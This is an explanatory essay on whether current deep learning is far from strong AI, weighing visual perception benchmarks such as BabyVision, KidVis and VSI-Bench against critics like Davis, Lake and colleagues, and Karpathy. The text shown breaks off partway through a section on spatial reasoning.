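# Is current deep learning far from strong AI? The evidence from visual understanding, common sense and motivation

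## What the argument claims

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train large artificial neural networks on examples instead of writing out rules. Nearly every well-known AI system of the past decade uses it. Since the early 2010s a number of researchers, some of whom build such systems themselves, have argued that deep learning is far from human-level intelligence because it lacks things a young child has. Bloomberg's *The Future of Computers Is the Mind of a Toddler* (2015) describes how Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method who then directed AI research at Facebook, illustrated this with a magic trick. He stood a pen on a table, held his phone in front of it and used sleight of hand to make the pen vanish before he lifted the phone away. A one-year-old gasps at this, a reaction that had no equivalent in the best software of 2015. LeCun said that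 very young babies don't care, and that only after a few months do they work out that something is wrong.

Researchers disagree about the age at which infants understand that hidden objects still exist. The psychologist Susan Hespos, in *Researchers trained an AI model to ‘think’ like a baby*, says that even two-month-olds understand that a hidden pen still exists. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a test in which a board moves towards a glass of water behind it and keeps going as if the glass were not there. Many six-month-olds are surprised, and almost all children have the understanding by their first birthday. The exact age matters little to the argument, because on any of these figures children have the expectation before they can speak in sentences and without being taught it.

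Critics make the same argument about other abilities: understanding what is happening in a picture, navigating three-dimensional space, answering everyday questions about bottles and spilled milk, and wanting something without being told to want it. Strong AI here means a system with human-level ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks. The argument has three premises: today's systems lack the ability in question (the lack premise), nothing can be strong AI without it (the necessity premise), and more data, more computing and small changes to present methods will not produce it (the method premise). The conclusion is that strong AI is far off.

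The conclusion needs all of these premises. If the necessity premise is false, strong AI could arrive with the gap still open. If the method premise is false, the gap may close simply because companies keep building larger models. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Tests can check the lack premise directly, and one new model can overturn it, but the method premise is a forecast about research that nobody has done yet.

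Some people accept only some of the premises. In Wired's *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense* (2018), for example, Yann LeCun agrees that deep learning needs too much data, cannot reason and has no common sense, but insists that deep learning, properly crafted, can provide the answer. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and raised about $1 billion for a firm built on the alternative. His statements are compatible because he holds the method premise for language models and, at least in 2018, denied it for deep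 learning as a whole. Whether he accepts the premise therefore depends on what counts as a "present method". Here the phrase covers large neural networks that engineers train by gradient descent on text, images and video, and then train further by reinforcement learning.

### What "strong AI" and "far" mean

Most recent writing calls strong AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of mental tasks it can do and how well it does them. The paper proposes to check this with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, organized by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities, and to report the result as a score from 0 to 100%. This definition is close to the sense of "strong AI" used here. The philosopher John Searle used the term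 for the claim that a machine running the right program would literally have a mind. A system could be strong AI in the sense used here without having a mind, so nothing below depends on whether Searle's claim is true. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (Świechowski, 2022) applies the term to an AI that surpasses humans in a given domain, which would include a good chess program.

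Whether the necessity premise is true depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that an extreme deficit in one mental faculty usually impairs the whole person, and applies the same principle to machines by defining general intelligence as adequacy in every domain. Under that definition, a system that cannot follow a simple physical event fails however good its mathematics is, so the necessity premise is true almost by definition. The premise is a stronger claim, and easier to doubt, if it means that a system without that ability could not do other things either, such as science.

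*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychometric definition, which is based on human ability tests, leaves out autonomous agency, so a system that never wanted anything could meet that definition. Świechowski deliberately sets motivation aside to keep his case against deep learning technical. The claim that strong AI needs motivation therefore requires a further argument.

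"Far" is just as ambiguous. It can mean many years away, as when Scientific American predicts that building a digital version of the child's brain will challenge computer scientists for decades. It can mean that a discovery is missing. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, told Bloomberg that the understanding of the brain, and of what it takes to build an intelligent system, was "kind of pre-Newton", and that nobody in a pre-Newtonian age is close to building a rocket. It can also mean a large gap in present performance. Davis (2013) mostly uses this sense in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, where he compares what programs get right with what people get right.

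A large gap in performance, a missing discovery and a long wait can each occur without the other two. A program meant to beat the world champion at the board game Go plays random moves before training, so its performance gap is about as large as it could be. But if the method is known and the computers are available, it may be champion within weeks. If the program instead stalls just below the champion and more training doesn't help, the gap is small and a discovery is missing, but somebody may make that discovery next month. If it is just below the champion and still improving, but so slowly that known methods need twenty more years of faster chips to win, the wait is long even though the gap is small and no discovery is missing. A poor test score is evidence of a gap in performance. To conclude from it that strong AI is decades away, a critic also needs the premise that known methods are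 not enough and some estimate of how long discoveries take.

### Davis on the state of the art in 2013

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his essay for a discussion of the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and quickly move far beyond it. He begins by saying he prays not to live to see it. He argues that it isn't close because some tasks that people do easily, often without conscious thought, are extremely hard to program. The main ones are vision, understanding language, and what he calls real-world reasoning.

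Davis takes his examples for vision and language from leading conference papers of 2010 and 2011. One program sorted pictures of birds into ducks, herons, hawks, owls and songbirds with a precision of about 40%. Another found pictures matching "horse and rider jumping" almost perfectly but failed almost completely on "person lying on sofa". Davis adds that success rates tend to level off well below human performance, after which gaining a few percentage points takes months of work. These were narrow tasks, and he thought that getting a program to watch a film and answer questions about it would not even have been a plausible project.

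Real-world reasoning was in a worse state. Davis's example is Wolfram Alpha, a question-answering system with a huge store of facts and formulas. It could give the distance from Jupiter to Mars on a particular day in 1604, but it could not answer whether a lunar eclipse ever comes one day and a solar eclipse the next. This never happens, because the Moon has to move to the opposite side of the Earth between the two, which takes about two weeks. Machines did even worse on everyday questions, which people find easier. If milk from a bottle overflows a pitcher, which of them is bigger? If bleach may have got into a glass of milk, is it safe to drink if you are careful not to swallow the bleach? Davis writes that after more than fifty years of research, no program could answer such questions.

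In his view, this weakness affects other tasks because they depend on the same knowledge. A reader sometimes has to know how pouring works to tell what "it" refers to in a sentence, and the test sentences known as Winograd schemas are based on this idea. Vision depends on such knowledge too. In a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen, a viewer can't see the table under the yellow cloth, the pegs or hooks holding up the scissors on the wall, or the hot-water knob behind the dish rack, but infers that they are there.

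Davis thinks it very unlikely that computing power, "Big Data" and incremental advances will bring radical change without a conceptual breakthrough, and he sees no way to guess how likely a breakthrough is. He says there is little justification for believing that the limitations will last another couple of decades, and even less for believing that they won't. He thinks a superintelligent machine might not need natural language and might manage with weaker vision than ours. But he regards an understanding of the real world as indispensable, at least for a machine that is to master science and technology, because anyone who cannot work out the eclipse question does not understand astronomy. He allows that some alien route to science is conceivable, though unlikely.

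The weakest part of Davis's argument is its evidence of plateaus. The papers he cites come from just before the rise of deep learning in vision. In 2012, a deep network nearly halved the best previous error rate on the hardest object-recognition test of the time (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*). Recognising objects is a different task from his and is not the same as reasoning about them, but such a large improvement would be unexpected during a plateau. Companies now also sell models that accept a story or a video clip along with questions about it, so the project he thought implausible is an ordinary product, whatever the quality of the answers. Whether this refuted his method premise depends on whether deep learning was an incremental advance or one of the breakthroughs he allowed for, and the essay gives no rule for telling them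 apart.

### How present systems work

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input, such as a picture or a text, is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Training starts from random weights. Engineers supply examples and a loss L, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. For every weight w, the computer calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, then adjusts w by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the procedure that computes all the derivatives ∂L/∂w efficiently, working back from the output.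 After very many steps, the network may accurately label pictures that were not in its training examples, although nobody has written a rule about pens, for instance, into it. Whatever it has learned is spread over the weights, which is one reason people can argue for years about what that is.

A language model is a network that does this with text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when the actual next token got a low probability. To write an answer, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. GPT-3, one of the largest such networks when Świechowski wrote in 2022, has 175 billion weights. A multimodal model also takes pictures or video. It typically turns each patch of an image into numbers of the same kind that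 represent tokens, then predicts text from the mixture. In the interview *AI for the Real World*, LeCun explains why he doubts that the method that works for words will also work for the physical world. Text consists of discrete symbols. When a hand lets go of a pen balanced on it, the pen will certainly fall, but nobody can predict in which direction, let alone predict every pixel of the video. He says he spent about ten years failing at this kind of prediction.

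Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more probable. The aim is to maximize the total reward over time, so the system can learn to make a move that lowers its reward now but raises the total. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from 160,000 games between human experts and then, as Lake and colleagues describe, played 30 million more against itself. Developers of language models use the same technique after training on text, with rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether code runs correctly. In all these cases people choose the reward, which is the starting point for the complaint that such systems have no goals of their own.

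A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. The score means little on its own. Guessing earns an average of 50% on questions with two possible answers, such as Davis's bottle and pitcher question, and 25% on questions with four. Scores on small tests are also noisy. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a 3-point lead over a rival may be luck. The human score used for comparison depends on which people the researchers recruited and how hard those people tried. The training data may also contain the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination, which can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory.

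### Lake and colleagues on what infants bring to learning

By 2016 the criticism had shifted from AI in general to deep learning. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, who work between psychology and computer science, acknowledged deep learning's successes but asked whether the networks learned and thought as people do. They distinguish recognising patterns from building models. Pattern recognition finds features associated with a label or a high reward, while a model of the world explains what a person sees and lets them imagine how things could have happened differently and plan how to bring something about. They argue that people learn mainly by building causal models from parts they can recombine, helped by what they learned from earlier tasks.

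Lake and colleagues argue that people start learning with two sets of expectations, which they call "start-up software". The first, intuitive physics, concerns objects. By two months, perhaps earlier, infants expect objects to persist, hold together, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. By about six months, they expect liquids to behave differently from solids. The second, intuitive psychology, concerns agents. Infants expect people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently, and from around three months they begin to tell a character who hinders others from a neutral one. Lake and colleagues focus on infants because whatever is present before a child learns other things is likely to be part of the foundation for that learning. Someone playing a new video game, such as their example of the Atari game Frostbite, already understands that it contains objects and that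 the figure on the screen is trying to get somewhere.

Lake and colleagues take no side on whether these expectations are inborn, which makes their argument harder to refute than a claim about innate knowledge would be. A network that learned intuitive physics from video would be a success by their standards, but they doubt that the usual training will produce one. Evolution built brains by trying out different structures over millions of years, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights inside a structure that an engineer has fixed. Building such representations from scratch in that way, they write, "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". Their premise about method is rather mild, since they say that the hope that bigger datasets and more computing will suffice deserves further exploration, and that they are not sure it is realistic.

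Lake and colleagues wrote that machines lagged strikingly in language. They expected language to progress together with the earlier abilities, because children understand objects and agents before they master speech and build the meanings of words on that understanding. Industry instead built language models that became fluent from text, and the question of whether they had also picked up any intuitive physics came later. Fluency without the supposed foundation would count against the idea that language has to rest on it, at least in machines. If the models do turn out to have the foundation, there is less reason to doubt that training can produce it.

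The paper also limits its scope, in a passage that people who cite it against deep learning tend to leave out. It is about AI inspired by human thought, and it "has little pertinence" to other work. A footnote quotes the textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds. Lake and colleagues do think that any approach to human-like AI would benefit from their ingredients, but that is a claim about a good way to build one kind of machine. A critic who wants to show that every strong AI must have intuitive physics needs a separate argument for that.

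## Understanding what a picture shows

Seeing involves several abilities, and a program can have one without the others. One is naming objects, such as a horse or a sofa. Another is perceiving fine detail, including shapes, positions and connections that have no convenient label, such as which of four tangled cables leads to the lamp. A third is understanding a scene, which means working out who is doing what, who knows about it and, sometimes, why it is funny. A program might label everything in a photograph of a surprise party, including the guests crouching behind the sofa, and still not infer that the woman opening the door doesn't know they are there.

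Deep networks became good at naming objects in the years after 2012, but critics said they still could not understand scenes. The best-measured weakness of recent multimodal models, though, is in perceiving fine detail.

### Obama's foot on the scale

A famous example of scene understanding comes from Andrej Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, a blog post whose full title adds that "we are really, really far away". Karpathy later led AI at Tesla. The post is about a photograph from August 2010. According to the caption, which Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, reproduces, the White House trip director Marvin Nicholson is weighing himself in a locker room in Texas while President Obama jokingly puts a toe on the scale. Karpathy asked what a computer would need to work out before the picture made sense, and gave this list:

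1. The picture shows a group of people in a hallway.
2. It contains three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections.
3. One of them is Obama, although his face covers only a few pixels. The suits help.
4. A man is standing on a scale. The scale is a few white pixels that blend into the background, so the viewer infers it from his posture and from what people do with scales.
5. Obama's foot is on top of the scale, which is a fact about three-dimensional space and not about where the shoe lies in the flat image.
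6. Pressing on a scale adds force, so it will show too high a weight.
7. The man doesn't know about this, because his field of view is limited and he is unlikely to feel such a slight push.
8. People are self-conscious about their weight, and in a few seconds the number will confuse him.
9. The people in the background find his coming confusion funny.
10. The joker is the president, which makes it a little funnier still.

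A person does all this in about half a second. One item on the list is wrong, since the caption places the scene in a locker room, not a hallway, but he still got the joke. A fair test would therefore give the most weight to the facts the joke depends on: the foot is on the scale, the scale will read too high, and the man doesn't know.

The post also contains a version of the method premise. Karpathy compared the pixels to the tip of an iceberg, with prior knowledge as the rest, and he doubted that more data and a few more training tricks would supply that knowledge. He asked how anyone would collect data on how a scale works, and thought that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. But the web contains a great many sentences about scales, weight and practical jokes, and language models train on them. Karpathy mentioned text only in passing, as something that others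 might "maybe" add to images and video.

### What later models did with the photograph

The Decoder reports that in May 2022 Roman Ring, one of the developers of DeepMind's multimodal model Flamingo, demonstrated the model on this photograph. In *Flamingo*, a lecture at Yale, Azerbayev (2023) used the list to motivate building such models and returned to it after explaining how Flamingo works. So researchers did treat the picture as a milestone. But a developer who demonstrates his own model chooses the questions and which conversation to publish, so the demonstration does not measure the model's ability. In another Flamingo demonstration that The Decoder describes, the model mistook a potato press for an ice crusher and identified it correctly after two hints from the user.

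Some failures on the photograph would not be evidence of poor vision either. In *Multimodal LLMs Demonstrate Ability to Identify Public Figures in Images*, the blogger minimaxir writes that ChatGPT and Claude "won't" name Obama from a picture, whereas Gemini will. The word "won't" suggests a policy against identifying people, which a tester could easily mistake for inability.

Success is even harder to interpret, because the picture is famous. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on the text and images of about 43 million web pages, and on more than two billion other images with captions or descriptions. Any page that reprints the photograph with the blog post explains the whole joke, and even a short caption gives away most of it. A model that explains the picture correctly may have worked it out or may be repeating what people wrote about it, and the answer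 will look much the same either way.

An easy way to test whether a model understands the picture is to change it. Someone could restage the scene with strangers, move the foot onto the floor beside the scale, or have the man on the scale look down at the foot. The joke fails in the last two versions, and a model that understood the original should detect this. Correct answers about a new set of staged pictures would be much stronger evidence of understanding than any number of correct answers about the Obama picture.

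Developers often cite scores on MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images, as evidence of visual understanding. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on it without any images. Part of a model's MMMU score therefore reflects general knowledge and good guessing.

### From pixels to tokens

Multimodal models differ in how they turn a picture into tokens, but Flamingo is well documented, and Alayrac and colleagues describe each step.

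The software first shrinks the picture to 320 × 320 pixels. If the original is 3,200 pixels wide, each block of 10 × 10 pixels becomes a single pixel, and a wire three pixels thick fades into the background. Shrinking also removes detail from objects that already cover few pixels, such as the scale in the Obama photograph.

A network called the vision encoder then turns the pixels into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing what is around one place in the image. The developers train this encoder separately, on pairs of images and captions. Training raises the similarity between a picture's numbers and those of its own caption, and lowers it for the captions of other pictures. The encoder therefore learns to keep information that helps identify the right caption. Few captions mention the exact curve of an edge or the place where two lines cross, so this training does little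 to make the encoder keep such details.

A third network then compresses the grid into 64 visual tokens, however large the grid is. In the simplest version, each token is a weighted average of the features, tᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ comes from place j in the grid and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Training determines which places get large weights. An image of 102,400 pixels gets one token for every 1,600 pixels. Each token is a long list of numbers and can hold much more than one colour, so 64 tokens may be plenty for a photograph of a dog but too few for a maze.

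The last step connects the visual tokens to a language model already trained on text. Extra layers between the model's existing ones let it use these tokens each time it predicts the next word. Even if the detail has survived the earlier steps, the model has also learned strong patterns from text about which words usually come next, and these can outweigh the picture.

Flamingo dates from 2022, and later models may use different image sizes. There is some direct evidence that image size matters. When Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo further on single tasks, they raised the resolution to 480 × 480 and also let the encoder's weights change. Results typically improved, and they attributed this partly to the higher resolution.

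### BabyVision

By 2024 researchers had begun to test basic perception separately from knowledge. On BLINK, a set of classical vision problems that need no expertise, people scored 95.7% and the leading models scored far lower. BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, extends this approach by comparing models with children.

The test's makers started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They defined 22 types of question and picked four or five example images for each type. They collected about 4,000 candidates by searching the internet for similar images, and discarded those that contained a lot of text or needed cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a written solution for each usable image. Two experts independently checked each question and kept it only if both agreed. The final test has 388 questions,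 of which 135 are multiple choice and 253 ask for a short answer such as a number.

Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reached 49.7%, averaged over three runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 34.4%. By category, the percentages were:

| Category | Example of a task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
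|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | find the one figure that differs from the rest | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 |
| Visual tracking | follow a line through a tangle | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Spatial perception | count stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 |
| Pattern recognition | choose the figure that continues a rotation | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| All questions | | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

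Other well-known models did much worse. Grok-4 scored 16.2% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2%, and the best model with openly available weights, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored 22.2%. If every multiple-choice question had four options, guessing on those questions alone would earn about 9% overall, so some of these systems were not far above chance. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU. This contrast is hard to explain unless success on MMMU's college-level questions depends much less on precise visual perception than it appears to.

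The averages hide large differences between tasks. On counting stacked blocks, where adults made no mistakes, the best model scored 20.5%. On one kind of line-following task, Gemini scored 83.3% while several other models scored zero. On another kind, in which models must say where each line ends, Gemini scored 13.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%. If the models had a single general ability to follow lines, their scores would not vary in this way.

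The comparison with children rests on much less evidence than the comparison with adults. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children all came from one school and had 45 minutes to answer. On these questions, most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

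Each question in the subset is worth 5 points, so Gemini scored four questions below the six-year-olds. For a score near 50% on 20 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 points, if the questions are treated as a random draw from all questions of this kind. The deficit is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. No child took the full test, so the 49.7% cannot be compared directly with children's scores. One of the best models beat the three-year-olds, which fits badly with the abstract's claim that these models fail at what "even 3-year-olds" do effortlessly. The 44-point gap to adults on 388 questions is too large to be luck, since the standard error there is about 2.5 points.

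The name BabyVision is also a bit misleading. Mentally unfolding a cube and predicting how a folded sheet will look are tasks from schoolbooks, not from experiments with infants, and even the adults got only 77.8% on the cubes. BabyVision shows that the models of late 2025 lacked visual skills that nearly every adult has. But a test on schoolchildren can't show whether children build everything else on those skills.

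### KidVis and the effect of size

A second test from early 2026 found a similar gap with different questions. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each, including reading clocks, assembling jigsaws, finding hidden figures and tracing paths. The images are sharp, measuring at least 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 67.33, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.51, and nearly all the open models scored below 40. Tracking was again the weak point, with GPT-5 scoring 48 and the children almost 96. Three children are too few to say much about six-year-olds in general, but these three would have to be very unusual to account for the whole 28-point gap.

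One of the tasks tests whether a model answers from the picture or from what such pictures usually show. It includes animals with the wrong number of legs, such as a five-legged cat. Wang and colleagues report that models frequently said the cat had four legs. What the language model had learned about normal cats outweighed the image. In the same way, a model could explain the Obama photograph "correctly" even after someone had moved the foot.

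Wang and colleagues also claim that larger models do not see better, which they call the "Scaling Law Paradox". If true, this would support the method premise. Their evidence comes from three families of open models. Qwen3-VL scored 34.31 with 4 billion weights, 38.58 with 8 billion and 36.27 with 30 billion. InternVL3.5 scored between 30 and 34 at sizes from 4 to 38 billion weights. LLaVA-Next rose from 23.78 with 8 billion to 30.09 with 72 billion, then stayed level at 110 billion.

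These numbers are not enough to support the claim. On 500 questions, a score in the high thirties has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fall from 38.58 to 36.27 may be noise. On BabyVision, by contrast, scores for one of the same families, Qwen3-VL, rose slowly with size after an initial dip. The versions that write out their reasoning scored 14.6% with 4 billion weights, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. Chen and colleagues nonetheless thought that progress might need new architectures or new training methods, which was a reasonable guess given how slow the rise was.

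Models can also be "larger" in different ways. The three versions of Flamingo, with 3, 9 and 80 billion weights, all used a vision encoder of the same size, and nearly all the added weights were in the language part. Alayrac and colleagues still found that accuracy on a standard test of questions about everyday photographs rose with model size, from 57.1% to 60.4% and then 67.6%. A bigger language model evidently helps with questions like these, because knowing what kitchens and streets usually contain makes them easier to answer. There is no reason to expect it to restore an edge that the encoder has discarded. A fair test of whether scale improves visual perception would use a larger encoder, higher resolution and more visual tokens, and none of the comparisons above does that on its own.

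People who talk of a paradox overlook a large improvement in the KidVis scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 40.05, and its GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 67.33. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about either model to show how much of the improvement came from size. But training on the published KidVis questions can't explain it, because KidVis appeared after both models did.

### Higher scores later in 2026

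BabyVision scores rose quickly after January. A compilation from later in 2026 lists results that developers reported for their own models. The highest is 82.0%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Taken at face value, that score closes almost three quarters of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the adults, and is 12 points below the adults' score.

A score that a developer reports for its own model deserves some caution, because the model may have seen the test material in training. BabyVision's questions and answers have been public since January, and its images came from the internet.

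Companies can also legitimately train on puzzles of the same kind, but this changes what the score means. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 new puzzles in the same way as the test and used reinforcement learning to train the version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights. After about three days on eight processors, its BabyVision score had risen from 13.1% to 17.9%. Completing flat patterns improved by almost 22 points, while visual tracking as a whole got slightly worse. This was a small effort on a small model, and a large company could put in thousands of times as much. A higher score after such training means that the model has learned to see better only if the skill carries over to new kinds of picture.

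Tools may also improve scores. Some systems can write and run code that enlarges part of an image, compares two regions pixel by pixel or follows a line of one colour. The score then measures the model and the code together, which is enough for a customer who just wants the blocks counted. Testing whether the network itself has a child's perception requires a score without tools.

We cannot know how much each of these contributed to the 82.0% until an outside group runs the same models, without tools, on unpublished questions. They seem unlikely to account for all of it, since GPT-5 had already improved so much on GPT-4o on questions that neither could have trained on. The lack premise looked strong for fine visual detail in January 2026, but by the end of the year a careful critic would have to restate it as a claim about a smaller gap of uncertain size.

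### Do models fail because they have to use words?

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models translate what they see into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words can't express. The exact curve of a boundary, for example, is harder to put into words than "a red car on a road". One of their examples shows a cup, a newspaper and an apple core, each connected by a winding line to a coloured bin. A person would run a finger along the cup's line to find its bin. Gemini instead described the line in sentences, as curving down and forming the outermost path on the left, and chose the wrong bin because it had switched lines at a crossing.

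The explanation fits some of the results. Models did relatively well on rotations and other patterns that follow a rule one can state. The extra training with reinforcement learning, which works by improving the written reasoning, did not improve their tracking.

However, this does not quite describe how the models work. In Flamingo, the language model receives visual tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words, and can draw on them again at every step of its answer. Words come in only when the model writes out its reasoning. If that made models perform worse, they should do better when they write less. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the largest Qwen3-VL. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 22.2%, against 19.5% for the other. Its biggest advantage, about 7 points, was in fine-grained discrimination, where words should be least useful. It did about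 2.5 points worse on spatial questions, but overall, reasoning in words seems to help more than it hurts.

A second part of the study, BabyVision-Gen, tests the idea more directly. Image generators answer 280 of the questions by drawing on the picture, for instance by circling the odd figure or tracing the way through the maze. If words are the obstacle, drawing should remove it, and tracking should benefit most. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right overall but only 6.7% on tracking, its lowest score in any category. All three generators tested scored 0% on mazes and on connecting lines, whereas Gemini scored 30% on mazes when answering in words. These results don't support the paper's introduction, which describes promising gains from drawing, especially in "visual tracking".

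The test isn't a clean refutation, because the generators are different models from those that answered in words, the questions are not quite the same, and a generator can understand a maze but lack the control to draw a thin line through it without touching a wall. Nano Banana Pro's score of 18.3% is also uncertain, since an appendix gives 25.0% under the same automatic scoring and 26.8% when people judged the drawings, with no explanation for the difference. Nobody tested humans on the drawing version. Still, in this test, letting a model draw did not bring out a hidden ability to see. A score on mazes can't settle the wider question of whether image and video generators might still learn more about the world than language models do.

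A simpler explanation is that much of the detail is lost before the image reaches the language model, because of the resolution, the captions used to train the encoder, or the small number of visual tokens. That would explain the poor results in both words and drawings. It would also fit the results of a study by Ramachandran (2026). *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* found that multimodal models do notably better on tasks about meaning than on tasks about geometry, and that they do worse than the best specialist vision models on every task in the study. Those specialist models are mostly deep networks too, so deep learning can extract this kind of detail when trained to. The weakness is in general-purpose models that learned about pictures largely from captions.

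Researchers could separate the two explanations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect specific information in a network's internal values. If a probe can tell from the visual tokens which bin the apple core's line leads to, but the model still names the wrong bin, then the encoder has captured the information and the error arises later, perhaps when the model puts its answer into words. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier. The obvious next steps would then be to try sharper images, more visual tokens and a better-trained encoder, all of which are small changes to present methods.

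## Understanding three-dimensional space

Sharper images would help a model follow a line across a page, but a photograph of a room poses a further problem because the room has depth and the photograph is flat. Someone sitting at a kitchen table uses several spatial abilities at once. She sees that the mug is nearer than the kettle. She recognises the mug when its handle points away from her, and can imagine turning it to see whether it would fit on the shelf. She knows that the sugar bowl is hidden behind the cereal box, and she can point to the front door through two walls because she has a rough mental map of the house. She can also work out that the mug on her left is on the right for the person sitting opposite.

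Children acquire these spatial abilities at different ages. The visual processes behind seeing solid shape emerge early in infancy but take years to develop fully, according to Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. The expectation that hidden objects persist also appears in the first year. Other spatial abilities are hard even for adults. On SPACE, a benchmark that Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) based on classic psychological tests in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, people scored 78.5% on imagining the rotation of a solid shape and 80.0% on taking another viewpoint. The complaint that machines lack what a young child has therefore fits depth and hidden objects much better than it fits mental rotation.

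### Why one picture fits many scenes

In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height h = f × H / Z, where f depends on the lens. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels. A car 1.5 metres high and 15 metres away appears 1,000 × 1.5 / 15 = 100 pixels tall. A toy car 10 centimetres high and 1 metre away also appears 1,000 × 0.1 / 1 = 100 pixels tall. If the toy is an accurate scale model, the two cars can't be distinguished by their outlines.

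A second picture, taken from a different place, helps to tell the toy from the real car. If the camera moves sideways by a distance B, a stationary object at distance Z shifts in the image by s = f × B / Z. Moving the camera 10 centimetres shifts the toy by 100 pixels and the real car by about 7. Anyone who knows f and B can calculate the distance from the shift, Z = f × B / s, and then the size from the distance. Video from a moving camera works the same way if the object stays still, because each frame is taken from a slightly different place.

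Two pictures give the shape of a scene but not its scale, unless we know how far the camera moved between them. A step of 1.5 metres shifts the real car by 100 pixels too, so without that distance the pictures fit both a toy street and a real one. People can judge scale because their eyes are a fixed distance apart, they can feel themselves move, and they know how big things usually are, for example that a drinks can is about 12 centimetres tall. A model that looks at a single photograph can rely only on the usual sizes of things, so a question about metres tests its knowledge of furniture sizes at least as much as its geometry.

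### Tests on rooms

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices and factories. The questions include how many cabinets a room contains, how far the keyboard is from the television, and which way to turn on a route. A numerical answer earns partial credit if it is close. It gets a tenth of the credit for each of ten error limits it stays under, which range from 50% down to 5% of the true value. If the true distance is 2 metres, an answer of 2.5 metres is off by 25% and earns half the credit.

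People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points higher than the best model of 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Researchers read that model's explanations for 163 wrong answers and attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning, such as confusing the camera's left with the room's left. They attributed few to misrecognised objects or misread questions. By late 2026, a specialised model with 10 billion weights, *SpatialMind* (2026), had reached 72.3%.

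A model can come close to the human average on VSI-Bench and still be far behind people at judging where things are. The human average is low mainly because people are poor at estimating metres. On questions about layout and order, they scored between 94% and 100%. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the multiple-choice questions alone, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 100. People scored 95.08 and GPT-5 scored 36.33.

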